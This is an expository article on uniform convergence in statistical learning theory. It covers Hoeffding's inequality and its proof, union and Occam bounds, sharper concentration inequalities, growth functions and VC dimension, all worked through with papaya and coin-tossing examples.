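# Uniform convergence in learning theory: Hoeffding's inequality, Sauer's lemma and when generalisation bounds are usable

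## Why can a low training error mislead?

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of what we can infer from a finite set of examples about cases outside that set. A learner (a person, or more often a program) picks a rule that gets most of the examples right, then applies it to new cases. The learner can easily count the rule's mistakes on the examples, but cannot directly observe its error rate on new cases, which is the number that matters. Uniform convergence is a guarantee that, on a large enough sample, the error rates on the sample and on new cases are very probably close simultaneously for every rule the learner might have picked.

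A rule's score on a sample is a fair estimate of its future performance if someone chose the rule before looking at the sample. A learner, however, uses the sample to choose the rule.

### The learner's problem

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) uses the example of someone who has never tasted a papaya and wants to predict from a fruit's colour and softness whether it will taste good. Colour and softness together form the input x, and the label y is 1 for tasty and 0 for not tasty. A hypothesis h is a rule that assigns a label to every possible input. The learner chooses a rule from the hypothesis class H, which must be fixed before the learner sees any data. For example, H could contain every rule of the form "tasty if colour and softness fall inside this rectangle", with one rule per rectangle.

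Papayas turn up in the market according to some probability distribution D over pairs (x, y). The learner knows nothing about D. Two fruits of the same colour and softness may taste different, in which case no rule based on those two features can always be right. The true error of a rule is

L(h) = the probability that h(x) ≠ y for a new pair (x, y) from D.

The learner can't compute this. After tasting n papayas, though, the learner can compute the empirical error (the "training error" of everyday machine learning):

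L̂(h) = (the number of the n examples that h mislabels) / n.

The difference L(h) − L̂(h) is the generalisation gap. A large positive gap is dangerous because the rule looks better than it is. The obvious way to learn is to choose a rule in H with the lowest empirical error. This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

Everything that follows assumes that the n examples are independent draws from D and that new cases also come from D. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning*, gives a simple example where the second assumption fails, in which a language model is trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then used on Twitter. The first assumption fails if a learner takes a thousand bites of one papaya, or if a sample is one toss of a fair coin copied n times. Each entry in the coin sample has the right distribution, with mean 1/2, but the sample average is always 0 or 1, so it misses the mean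 by 1/2 however large n is.

### Bad luck and selection

If the learner fixes a rule h in advance, each example is a mistake with probability L(h), so the expected value of L̂(h) is exactly L(h). The error on a particular sample can still be far from L(h). If 70% of the island's papayas are tasty, the probability that none of five papayas will be tasty is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. The rule "no papaya is tasty" then has an empirical error of zero and a true error of 70%. With ten papayas, the probability of such bad luck drops to about six in a million. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that an average strays far from its expectation, and this limit shrinks as the sample grows.

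The other source of trouble is selection, and it needs no odd-looking sample. Take 1,000 rules that are worthless by construction: each one labels every example by tossing a fair coin, so each has a true error of 1/2. Test all of them on the same 10 examples. A given rule gets all 10 right with probability (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1024, about 0.1%. The chance that every one of the 1,000 rules makes at least one mistake is

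(1 − 1/1024)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.376.

So with probability about 62%, at least one rule has a perfect score. ERM will then return a rule with an empirical error of 0 and a true error of 1/2. The calculation comes from *Is Learning Feasible?*, a Caltech lecture by Abu-Mostafa (2012), in which the rules are 1,000 coins and a perfect score is ten heads (the slide gives roughly 63%). Even when no rule is perfect, the best score is nearly worthless as evidence, because the chance that some rule gets nine or more right is above 99.99%.

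The good score comes from searching through 1,000 rules, and the 10 examples here may be entirely typical of D. More data still helps. On 20 examples, the chance that one of the 1,000 guessers is perfect falls below 0.1%, but with a million guessers it rises back to 61%. Doubling the number of examples roughly offsets squaring the number of rules.

This point was once controversial. *Alexey Chervonenkis's Bibliography* (Gammerman and Vovk, 2015) describes arguments in Moscow in the 1960s, when Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found that the amount of data a learner needs depended on the number of candidate rules. Many colleagues, some of them distinguished, thought the dependence unnecessary. They reasoned that a probabilistic statement that holds for each rule must also hold for the rule that the algorithm chose. In the summer of 1965 Chervonenkis answered one of them, Yakov Khurgin,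 with a comparison. The chance that a person met at random in Moscow has syphilis may be one in 100,000, but it is much higher at a venereal clinic in Moscow, and looking for the best rule is like going to the clinic. The example of the guessers supports him, because the probability of at least one mistake is 99.9% for each rule separately but 38% for the rule with the best score.

Selection also biases results on test sets, the data that practitioners hold back for a final check. Seldin imagines an analyst who tests one classifier on held-out data, dislikes the result, trains a neural network instead, and keeps the network because it did better on the same data. The network's score is now a biased estimate of its true error, because the analyst used the test set to choose it. The bias is slight with two candidates, but an analyst who compares thousands of models on one test set is closer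 to someone choosing among the guessers.

### A guarantee for every rule at once

If the trouble is that the chosen rule depends on the sample, one remedy is to demand a guarantee that covers every rule the learner could have chosen. A class H has the uniform convergence property if, for every accuracy ε > 0 and every failure probability δ > 0, there is a sample size n₀ such that for every distribution D and every n ≥ n₀,

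P( |L(h) − L̂(h)| ≤ ε for every h in H ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The words "for every h in H" are inside the probability. If they were outside, the statement would guarantee only that each rule separately has a small gap with high probability, and some rule may still have a large gap on a typical sample. Chervonenkis's colleagues had this weaker statement in mind. The sample size n₀ may depend on ε, δ and the class, but not on D, because the learner doesn't know D.

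The idea is older than machine learning. *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* (Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, 2026) gives the Glivenko–Cantelli theorem of 1933 as the classical example. The theorem shows that, for a large sample of numbers, the fraction at or below t is close to the true probability for all thresholds t simultaneously. Vapnik and Chervonenkis extended this to general classes of events in a three-page note of 1968, which Bottou credits with the "true beginnings of Statistical Learning Theory" (*In hindsight*, 2013). They published the proofs in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971), where they recover Glivenko's theorem as a special case. Valiant came to learning from computer science and asked what a machine can learn in a reasonable number of steps. The PAC model ("probably approximately correct") goes back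 to his paper *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984).

Uniform convergence is useful because it makes ERM safe, and the proof takes four lines. Write ĥ for the rule that ERM picks and h* for the rule in H with the lowest true error. Suppose the sample is one on which every rule's gap is at most ε in either direction. Then:

1. L(ĥ) ≤ L̂(ĥ) + ε, because the gap of ĥ is at most ε.
2. L̂(ĥ) ≤ L̂(h*), because ERM picked a rule with the lowest empirical error.
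3. L̂(h*) ≤ L(h*) + ε, because the gap of h* is at most ε too.
4. Together, L(ĥ) ≤ L(h*) + 2ε.

Only the first line needs the guarantee to be uniform. The best rule h* depends on D and on the class, and the sample has no influence on which rule it is, so a bound for a single fixed rule would do for line 3. The rule ĥ could turn out to be any member of H, and that is why the guarantee has to cover them all. (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David start from gaps of ε/2 and end with ε, which is the same result.)

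The true error of the rule ERM chooses can exceed the best rule's by the full 2ε. Suppose each rule's true and empirical errors differ by at most ε = 3 percentage points, and the best rule has a true error of 10% but an empirical error of 13%. Another rule has a true error of 16% and also an empirical error of 13%. Because the two rules tie, ERM may choose the worse one, whose true error is 6 points higher.

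All of this holds on a good sample, and δ is the probability of drawing a bad one. It isn't the share of rules that have large gaps, or the share of new papayas that the chosen rule gets wrong. Suppose 1,000 visitors to the island each collected their own sample of n papayas, with n large enough for δ = 0.05. We would expect at most about 50 of them to have a sample on which some rule's gap exceeds ε, and they couldn't tell this from their own data. A learner generally can't reduce δ to zero, because there is always a small chance that a random sample consists of nearly identical papayas. In the term "probably approximately correct" (PAC), "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε.

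Some classes don't have this property. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over a square, and exactly half of the square's area is tasty. Consider the rule that repeats the known label for any input in the sample and answers "not tasty" everywhere else. Its empirical error is 0, but its true error is 1/2, because the chance of meeting exactly the same colour and softness again is zero, so it gets every new tasty papaya wrong. This is true however large the sample is. Any class that contains all rules that answer "tasty" only on some finite set of inputs therefore has a rule with a gap of 1/2 on every sample, and no n₀ exists.

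A finite class can also cause trouble in practice if it is big enough. Seldin asks for a rule that predicts from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. There are 2n students, the class contains all 2²ⁿ possible tables, and the learner sees n random draws. Some table fits the sample perfectly. But the learner has seen at most half of the students and can only guess about the others, so the expected true error is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Some infinite classes, such as the thresholds of Glivenko and Cantelli, cause no trouble. For binary labels, the good classes are those with a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

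### A small gap is not a small error

The bound L(ĥ) ≤ L(h*) + 2ε compares ERM with the best rule in the class, which may still be terrible. If the class contains only the rule "no papaya is tasty", ERM must return that rule, so selection can't increase the error. The gap between training error and true error shrinks as the sample grows, but the true error stays at 70%, the share of papayas that are tasty.

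Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a less trivial example with 19 possible labels instead of two. Inputs and labels are the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic modulo 19, and the learner sees that the unknown function sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Both f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 fit these data, although f₁ sends 0 to 0 and f₂ sends 0 to 9. The class of all polynomials of degree at most three has 130,321 members, enough to overfit three data points badly. The class of straight lines has only 361 and is much safer in that respect. But if the truth is f₂, a straight line can agree with it on at most 3 of the 19 inputs, so when all inputs are equally likely, every straight line has a true error of at least 16/19, or about 84%. A different class of 361 polynomials, those that begin with x³ − 4x²,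 contains f₂ and would do well in this case, but it would do badly if the truth were f₁.

The learner cannot choose between the two small classes by counting their rules. It has to choose before the data arrive, based on some prior view of the problem. A larger class is more likely to contain a good rule, but also more likely to contain a poor one that scores well by luck. Uniform convergence does let the learner detect when a class contains no good rule. On a large enough sample of f₂, the best straight line would have an empirical error near 84%, and the learner would know that the class was wrong.

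## How far can an average stray from its expectation?

Suppose we fix a rule h before tasting any papayas. Let Xᵢ be 1 if h mislabels the i-th fruit and 0 otherwise. The values X₁, …, Xₙ are independent, each has expectation L(h), and their average is the empirical error L̂(h). The generalisation gap for h is therefore the distance between an average and its expectation.

Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that this distance is large. If X₁, …, Xₙ are independent, lie between 0 and 1 and have the same expectation μ, then for every ε > 0

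P( |average − μ| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

The result depends on nothing else about their distribution. It comes from Hoeffding's *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*, published in 1963 and reprinted in his collected works in 1994.

An example from Seldin shows the strength of Hoeffding's inequality. The chance of eight or more heads in 10 tosses of a fair coin is 5.5%. Markov's inequality, which uses only the expectation, gives an upper limit of 5/8. Chebyshev's inequality, which also uses the variance, gives 28%, and the one-sided form of Hoeffding's, exp(−2nε²), gives 17%. All three limits are loose, but for 80 or more heads in 100 tosses, Markov's is still 5/8 and Chebyshev's is 2.8%, while Hoeffding's is about 1.5 in 100 million.

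### The proof

We only need to bound the probability that the average is too high, because the same argument applied to 1 − X₁, …, 1 − Xₙ bounds the probability that it is too low. Adding the two bounds gives the factor 2.

The proof starts from Markov's inequality, P(Z ≥ a) ≤ E[Z]/a, which holds for any random variable Z that is never negative and any a > 0. This is true because Z/a is at least 1 when Z ≥ a and at least 0 otherwise, so its expectation is at least P(Z ≥ a). The average is at least μ + ε exactly when the sum S = (X₁ − μ) + … + (Xₙ − μ) is at least nε. Let λ be any positive number.

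1. S ≥ nε is the same event as exp(λS) ≥ exp(λnε), and exp(λS) is never negative. By Markov's inequality, P(S ≥ nε) ≤ exp(−λnε) · E[exp(λS)].
2. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and for independent quantities the expectation of a product is the product of the expectations. So E[exp(λS)] is the product of the n factors E[exp(λ(Xᵢ − μ))].
3. Each factor is at most exp(λ²/8). This is Hoeffding's lemma, and its proof follows below.
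4. Together, P(S ≥ nε) ≤ exp(nλ²/8 − λnε). This holds for every positive λ, so we can pick the one that makes the exponent smallest, which is λ = 4ε. The exponent becomes 2nε² − 4nε² = −2nε².

Textbooks call this use of an exponential with a free parameter the Chernoff method, after Herman Chernoff, although *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics* (2018) traces the central step to Bernstein in the 1920s.

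For the lemma, note that the curve exp(λx) bends upwards, so between x = 0 and x = 1 it lies on or below the straight line joining its two ends: exp(λx) ≤ 1 − x + x·exp(λ). Taking expectations gives E[exp(λX)] ≤ 1 − μ + μ·exp(λ), with equality if X is always 0 or 1. Multiply both sides by exp(−λμ) and take logarithms. The logarithm of E[exp(λ(X − μ))] is then at most

φ(λ) = ln(1 − μ + μ·exp(λ)) − λμ.

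Both φ and its first derivative are zero at λ = 0. The second derivative is q(1 − q), where q = μ·exp(λ) / (1 − μ + μ·exp(λ)). Since q lies between 0 and 1, q(1 − q) is at most 1/4. Integrating this bound twice from 0 gives φ(λ) ≤ λ²/8, which completes the proof.

### 738 papayas

To turn the inequality into a sample size, set 2 exp(−2nε²) equal to δ and solve for n:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = δ = 0.05, ln(2/δ) = ln 40 is about 3.689, and dividing by 2ε² = 0.005 gives 737.8. So 738 examples are enough for the rule's empirical error to be within 5 percentage points of its true error with probability at least 95%. If the only concern is that the empirical error may be too far below the true error, the one-sided form applies. It replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(1/δ), so 600 examples are enough.

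With Hoeffding's inequality, greater accuracy requires many more samples, but greater confidence requires relatively few. Halving ε from 0.05 to 0.025 quadruples the sample from 738 to 2,952, while reducing δ a hundredfold, from 0.05 to 0.0005, only raises it from 738 to 1,659. With Chebyshev's inequality, the same change in δ would raise the sample from 2,000 to 200,000.

For a fair coin, the real probability of straying by 5 points in 738 tosses is about 0.7%, and roughly 400 tosses would have been enough. The figure of 738 is therefore about twice what is needed in the worst case, and the bound can't be improved much without knowing more about the X's. *A Simple and Combinatorial Approach to Proving Chernoff Bounds and Their Generalizations* (Kuszmaul, 2025) gives lower bounds that match bounds of this type up to constant factors in the exponent. According to *On Hoeffding's inequalities*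 (Bentkus, 2004), nobody improved on Hoeffding's results until 1995, when Talagrand inserted some missing factors.

Step 2 of the proof uses independence, but Hoeffding showed that the bound also holds for sampling without replacement. If a taster draws n papayas from a crate without putting any back, the draws are dependent, because drawing bad fruit leaves a higher proportion of good fruit in the crate. Seldin's intuition is that the remaining fruit pulls the average back towards μ. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the crate, so 738 papayas are enough for a crate of 2,000 or an island's whole harvest.

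### Why the rule must come first

If the learner chooses h after seeing the sample, whether h mislabels the first fruit also depends on the other n − 1 fruits, because they influenced the choice. The X's are then no longer independent, so the factorisation in step 2 fails. Their expectation is also no longer L(h), so bounding the distance between the average and its expectation would not bound the distance between the average and L(h).

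The rule that memorises the sample is an extreme case. Its gap is always 1/2, so a gap that large has probability 1. If we ignored the condition and put n = 738 and ε = 1/2 into the inequality, we would conclude that this probability is at most 2 exp(−369), which is less than 10⁻¹⁵⁹.

### What the inequality wastes when errors are rare

Suppose a fixed rule makes no errors in 10,000 trials, and we want an upper bound on its true error with 95% confidence. The one-sided Hoeffding bound is √(ln 20 / 20,000), or about 1.2%. We can also calculate the bound exactly. A rule with true error L gets all n trials right with probability (1 − L)ⁿ. For n = 10,000, this falls below 0.05 once L exceeds 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000), or about 0.03%, so the Hoeffding bound is about forty times as large as the exact one. *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) gives the general formula for the exact bound at confidence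 1 − δ, which is 1 − exp(−ln(1/δ)/n).

Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) uses the simpler and very slightly larger limit ln(1/δ)/n. For δ = 0.05, this is ln(20)/n, or about 3/n, which is known in medical statistics as the "rule of three". If none of 1,500 patients has a bad reaction, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 in 1,500.

Hoeffding's lemma can be loose because the last step of its proof replaces q(1 − q) with 1/4. At λ = 0, q(1 − q) equals μ(1 − μ), the variance of a single 0-or-1 value, so using 1/4 gives every rule the variance of a fair coin. A rule with a true error of 1% has a variance of 0.0099, about 25 times smaller.

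The remedy is to leave φ as it is and choose the best λ for it. The result is the kl form of Chernoff's bound, which *Five Proofs of Chernoff's Bound with Applications* (2018) takes as the basic one. Define

kl(q‖μ) = q ln(q/μ) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − μ)).

This is the relative entropy between two coins, one with probability of heads q and the other μ. It is zero when they are equal and grows as they move apart. For a fixed rule with true error L and any q < L,

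P( L̂ ≤ q ) ≤ exp(−n·kl(q‖L)).

So with probability at least 1 − δ, either L is no larger than L̂ or kl(L̂‖L) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n. The largest L that satisfies this inequality has no closed form, but binary search finds it quickly.

Two lower bounds on kl lead back to simpler inequalities. Since kl(q‖L) ≥ 2(L − q)², the kl form implies Hoeffding's inequality for errors, and so is never worse. And since kl(q‖L) ≥ (L − q)²/(2L) when q < L, it also implies the multiplicative Chernoff bound,

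P( L̂ ≤ (1 − γ)L ) ≤ exp(−nLγ²/2),

in which γ measures the deviation as a fraction of L. Rearranged, this means that L − L̂ is at most √(2L·ln(1/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − δ. Hoeffding's inequality gives √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) instead. The multiplicative form is therefore better when L is below 1/4 and worse when L is above it.

Bernstein's inequality takes the variance into account directly. If each value has variance at most ν, then with probability at least 1 − δ

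μ ≤ average + √(2ν·ln(1/δ)/n) + ln(1/δ)/(3n).

For 0-or-1 errors, Bernstein's inequality gives much the same result as the multiplicative form, because the variance L(1 − L) is close to L when L is small. It is more useful for losses that can also take values between 0 and 1. Seldin's extreme example is a loss that always equals 1/2. Its average always equals its expectation, but the kl form gives the same bound as for a fair coin, with an uncertainty of order 1/√n. Bernstein's inequality leaves only the 1/n term, because the variance ν is 0. In practice ν is usually unknown. The empirical Bernstein inequality, which Maurer and Pontil published in 2009, uses the sample variance instead, but replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ) and the last term with 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

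The table gives the upper limit on the true error, with one-sided 95% confidence, for a fixed rule and 10,000 examples.

| Errors in 10,000 | Hoeffding | Multiplicative Chernoff | Empirical Bernstein | kl | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.22% | 0.06% | 0.09% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 2.22% | 1.28% | 1.36% | 1.26% | 1.18% |
| 3,000 | 31.22% | 31.37% | 31.33% | 31.13% | 30.76% |

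The choice of inequality hardly matters when a rule makes 3,000 errors, but when it makes none, the choice changes the bound on its true error by a factor of forty. Showing with 95% confidence that a rule with no observed errors has a true error of at most 5% takes 600 examples with Hoeffding's inequality, where the required n grows like 1/ε², but only 60 with the limit ln(1/δ)/n, where it grows like 1/ε.

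### A million rules

So far there has been only one rule, and nothing to learn. Suppose now that the class contains M rules, all fixed in advance. For each of them, the probability of drawing a sample on which its gap is ε or more is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). The union bound is the fact that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. So

P( some rule in the class has a gap of ε or more ) ≤ 2M exp(−2nε²),

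and the sample size becomes

n = ln(2M/δ) / (2ε²).

This is the first real case of uniform convergence, and it covers whichever of the M rules the learner picks. Having M rules instead of one adds ln M to the numerator. For a million rules and ε = δ = 0.05, ln(40,000,000) is about 17.5, and the number of examples needed rises from 738 to 3,501. For a trillion rules it is 6,264. Each doubling of the class adds about 139 examples. With 3,501 examples, the four-line argument for ERM then guarantees a rule whose true error is within 10 percentage points of the best of the million.

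Any of the sharper inequalities can replace Hoeffding's. A rule with a true error above ε gets all n examples right with probability less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−εn). So the probability that at least one such rule among M rules gets them all right is at most M exp(−εn). With a million rules, 337 examples are enough to be 95% sure that every rule that gets them all right has a true error of at most 5%.

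The union bound adds up the probabilities of separate events, so it overstates the chance that at least one happens if they often happen together. For the 1,000 coin-tossing guessers, the exact probabilities of a perfect score on 10 examples add up to 1,000/1,024, or 98%, but the chance that at least one guesser is perfect is 62%. On 20 examples, both figures round to 0.095%, because two guessers are hardly ever perfect on the same sample. The overstatement is serious when rules resemble each other. A million copies of one rule need 738 examples, just as one copy does, but the formula gives 3,501.

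Taking the logarithm of M also doesn't keep the bound small if the class grows too fast. In Seldin's example of the student ID numbers, the class has 2²ⁿ tables for n examples, so ln M is 2n·ln 2. The n cancels, and the one-sided bound on the gap is never below √(ln 2), or about 0.83, however many students the learner has seen.

### Spreading the risk unequally

The calculation for M rules divides the failure probability δ into M equal shares. Nothing in the union bound requires the shares to be equal. Give each rule h a weight π(h) ≥ 0, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and allow the bound for h to fail with probability π(h)δ. The total probability of failure is still at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ every rule in the class satisfies

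L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √( ln(1/(π(h)δ)) / (2n) ).

This is the Occam bound. With π(h) = 1/M it is the one-sided bound for a finite class. It also works for an infinite class if the class is countable, meaning that its rules can be arranged in a list. If the i-th rule on the list has weight 1/(i(i+1)), the weights add up to 1. The term ln(1/π(h)) in the bound is then ln 2, about 0.7, for the first rule and about 27.6 for the millionth, twice what it would be in a class of a million rules with equal weights.

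A natural way to choose the weights is by description length. If every rule has a binary code, and no code is the beginning of another, then the weights 2^(−length) add up to at most 1, and each bit adds ln 2 to ln(1/weight). With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the allowance for the gap is 6.0 percentage points for a 100-bit rule and 18.7 points for a 1,000-bit rule. This preference for short descriptions explains the name. *Occam's razor* (1987) showed that a learner succeeds in Valiant's sense if it can efficiently find a rule that fits the examples and is nearly as short as possible.

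Seldin applies the idea to decision trees of unlimited depth. A tree that asks d yes-or-no questions before each answer has 2ᵈ leaves, so there are 2^(2ᵈ) ways to label them. He gives the trees of depth d a total weight of 1/2^(d+1), divided equally among them. On the same 10,000 examples, the allowance is 2.4 points for a tree of depth 3 and 19 points for one of depth 10. The learner can choose the tree with the lowest sum of training error and allowance, and the guarantee holds for that tree.

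The weights must not depend on the sample. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to each rule with failure probability π(h)δ, which must be fixed before the data are seen, as must the rule. Otherwise a learner could find the rule that scored best, give it weight 1, and get the same allowance as if it had tested only that rule. Among the 1,000 guessers on 10 examples, the winner almost always gets nine or ten right. With weight 1 and δ = 0.05, its allowance would be 0.39, so the bound on its true error would be at most 49%, although the true error is 50%. A guarantee that should fail at most 5% of the time would fail more than 99.99% of the time. Equal weights fixed in advance give an allowance of 0.70, which makes the bound correct but useless.

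The weights needn't express anyone's real beliefs, though, and a poor choice makes the bound looser but still valid. Langford's example is a forecast of "no rain" every day, which is wrong on 38 days out of 100. If the forecaster fixed that rule in advance, Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.1 puts its true error between 26% and 50%. If the rule was one of many candidates and had a weight of 0.1, the interval widens to 22–54%. Exact binomial probabilities narrow the two intervals to 30–47% and 26–51%.

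The same division of δ works with any bound for a single rule, as *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) points out. *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (2013) uses it with the multiplicative Chernoff bound. If the 100-bit rule makes no errors on its 10,000 examples, a tighter bound can lower the limit on its true error from 6.0% to about 0.7%.

Langford also proved that the version with exact binomial probabilities is close to the best possible. For any choice of weights, sample size and number of training errors, he constructs a learning problem on which the bound fails with probability at least δ − δ², which is 4.75% for δ = 0.05. Each rule predicts from its own feature, and the features' errors are independent. *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) still calls the Occam bound the tightest bound that uses only training data. This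 holds only when the learner has no extra information, such as knowledge that many of the rules are nearly identical.

### Where the counting stops

The class of rules "tasty if the softness is at most t", with one rule for every real number t, is uncountable, so we cannot give every rule a positive weight. At most two rules can have a weight of 1/2 or more, at most three can have 1/3 or more, and so on, because otherwise the total would exceed 1. We could therefore list every rule with a positive weight by going through these groups in order. The real numbers cannot all be listed, so some rules have weight zero, and the Occam bound for them is infinite.

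One way around this is to round t. A computer that stores t in 32 bits can represent at most 2³² thresholds, and for ε = δ = 0.05 the finite-class formula gives a sample size of 5,174. Storing t in 64 bits raises this to 9,611, although the extra thresholds are practically indistinguishable from the old ones. The sample size therefore depends on the storage format, which is unrelated to the papayas.

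Yet the Glivenko–Cantelli theorem guarantees uniform convergence for these rules, so the obstacle is the method of counting. Infinitely many thresholds lie between two neighbouring softness values in the sample, and all of them make the same mistakes on the sample, but the union bound adds a separate failure probability for each one.

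## How can infinitely many rules be counted?

Rules that label a sample the same way are indistinguishable on that sample, so we count the different ways the class can label it. This count is finite even for an infinite class, because n fruits have only 2ⁿ possible labellings.

Thresholds can produce very few of the possible labellings of a sample. When n fruits are lined up from least to most soft, with no ties, the rule "tasty if the softness is at most t" labels every fruit up to some point 1 and every fruit after it 0. The value of t only decides where the 1s stop, and there are n + 1 possible places. A sample of 738 papayas has 2⁷³⁸ conceivable labellings, a number with 223 digits, but thresholds produce at most 739 of them, whether a computer stores t in 32 bits, in 64 bits or exactly.

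The growth function Π(n) of a class is the largest number of distinct labellings that its rules can produce on any set of n points. The definition uses the largest number because some sets of points allow more labellings than others, and the learner doesn't know which points the sample will contain. Like the sample size in the definition of uniform convergence, Π(n) depends on the class and not on the distribution D. It is at most 2ⁿ, and at most M for a finite class of M rules.

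Thresholds on a line, also called rays, have Π(n) = n + 1. The next simplest case is intervals, such as "tasty if the softness is between a and b" for a fruit that should be neither hard nor mushy. The 1s form a single unbroken block. Its first and last fruit determine a non-empty block, which gives n(n + 1)/2 possibilities, and the labelling with no 1s adds one more. So Π(n) = 1 + n(n + 1)/2, or 272,692 for 738 papayas.

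### Shattering and the VC dimension

Direct counts like these soon become hard, and it is usually easier to find the largest number of points for which the class can produce every labelling. A class shatters a set of n points if its rules produce all 2ⁿ labellings. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if it shatters arbitrarily large sets.

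The definition contains a "there is" and a "for every", and proofs about VC dimension go wrong when someone swaps them:

- To show that d is at least k, find one set of k points and check that the class produces every labelling of it. Other sets of k points may fail, and that doesn't matter.
- To show that d is less than k, take an arbitrary set of k points and find a labelling that no rule in the class produces. The argument has to work for every set of k points, although the missing labelling may differ from set to set.

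If a class shatters a set, it also shatters every subset of that set, so a class that shatters no set of k points shatters no larger set.

Rays have d = 1 because a threshold can be set to accept or reject a single fruit, but no threshold can accept the softer of two fruits and reject the harder one. Intervals have d = 2 because they can accept neither, either or both of two points, but they cannot accept the outer two of three points and reject the middle one.

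A finite class of M rules has d ≤ log₂ M, since shattering d points takes at least 2ᵈ different rules. A million rules can therefore shatter at most 19 points. The value of d can be far below this bound. For example, the class of 2³² thresholds that fit into 32 bits has d = 1.

### Rectangles, lines and half-spaces

The rule from the papaya example, "tasty if colour and softness fall inside this rectangle", belongs to a class with VC dimension 4. To show that the dimension is at least 4, Topics in Learning Theory's *The Combinatorial Core of Learning* (2026) places four points in a diamond, at (0, 2), (0, −2), (−2, 0) and (2, 0). A rectangle whose sides are at distance 1 from the centre contains none of them, and moving one side out to distance 3 adds the point it faces. The four sides move independently, so all 16 labellings are possible. Four points at the corners of an upright square would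 not work, because a rectangle that contains two opposite corners contains all four.

For the upper bound, we choose a leftmost, a rightmost, a highest and a lowest point from any five points. These are at most four distinct points, so at least one is left over, and it lies within their horizontal and vertical range. Any upright rectangle that contains the chosen points also contains the leftover one, so no such rectangle can produce the labelling that accepts the chosen points and rejects the leftover one.

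Let the rule be a straight line in the plane, with tasty fruit on one side and the rest on the other. Lines shatter three points that form a triangle, since a line can cut off any one corner or leave all three on the same side. They don't shatter three points in a row, but d is still at least 3 because one shattered set is enough. Lines can't shatter any set of four points, and the proof generalises to any number of dimensions.

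In k dimensions, a half-space rule accepts x if w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ + b ≥ 0. The VC dimension of these rules is k + 1. Sutherland (2025), in *Growth Functions and VC Dimension*, shatters the origin and the k points with one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest 0. Let the wanted labels be s₀ for the origin and s₁, …, sₖ for the other points, each +1 or −1. With b = s₀/2 and wᵢ = sᵢ, the expression equals s₀/2 at the origin and sᵢ + s₀/2 at the i-th other point. These values have the same signs as s₀ and sᵢ, so half-spaces can produce every labelling of the k + 1 points.

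That no k + 2 points can be shattered follows from Radon's theorem, which Karlin (2017), in *Algorithms and Uncertainty*, proves along the way:

1. Append a 1 to each of the k + 2 points. This gives k + 2 vectors in k + 1 dimensions, so they are linearly dependent. There are numbers α₁, …, αₖ₊₂, not all zero, for which the sum of the αᵢxᵢ is zero and, because of the appended 1s, the sum of the αᵢ is zero too.
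2. Some αᵢ are then positive and some negative. Let A be the points with positive αᵢ, let B be the rest, and let C be the sum of the positive αᵢ.
3. Move the negative terms to the other side and divide by C. One side is now a weighted average of the points in A, the other is a weighted average of the points in B, and the two are equal. Call this common point z.
4. Suppose a half-space accepted all of A and rejected all of B. A weighted average of accepted points is always accepted, and a weighted average of rejected points is always rejected. The point z would be both, which is impossible.

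For four points in the plane, z is either where the two diagonals cross or one of the four points, lying inside or on the edge of the triangle formed by the other three. Half-spaces whose boundary must pass through the origin have one fewer degree of freedom, and for them d = k. The proof of this needs some care when points lie on the boundary, a case that Sutherland notes Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David overlooked in their textbook.

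### One parameter, infinite dimension

The VC dimension does not always equal the number of adjustable parameters in a rule, although it does in the examples so far: one for a ray, two for an interval, four for a rectangle and k + 1 for a half-space in k dimensions.

Convex polygons already don't quite fit this idea. If the class contains polygons with any number of corners, it has no fixed number of parameters, and its VC dimension is infinite. For any n points on a circle and any subset of three or more, the polygon with its corners at the chosen points contains none of the others. For one or two chosen points, a thin enough triangle can contain them and exclude the rest. So the class shatters n points for every n, and Π(n) = 2ⁿ.

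A sine wave breaks the idea completely. Consider the rules "accept x if sin(ωx) > 0", with the single parameter ω. Take the n points 1, 2, 4, …, 2ⁿ⁻¹ and any labels y₁, …, yₙ. Write ω = 2πθ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 with the binary digits

θ = 0.b₁b₂…bₙ1, with bᵢ = 1 − yᵢ.

Whole turns don't change the sine, so its value at the point 2ⁱ⁻¹ depends only on the fractional part of 2ⁱ⁻¹θ. Multiplying θ by 2ⁱ⁻¹ moves the binary point i − 1 places to the right, so that fractional part is 0.bᵢbᵢ₊₁…bₙ1. If bᵢ = 0, it lies strictly between 0 and 1/2, so the angle is less than half a turn and the sine is positive. If bᵢ = 1, it lies strictly between 1/2 and 1, so the sine is negative. The rule therefore gives the i-th point the label yᵢ.

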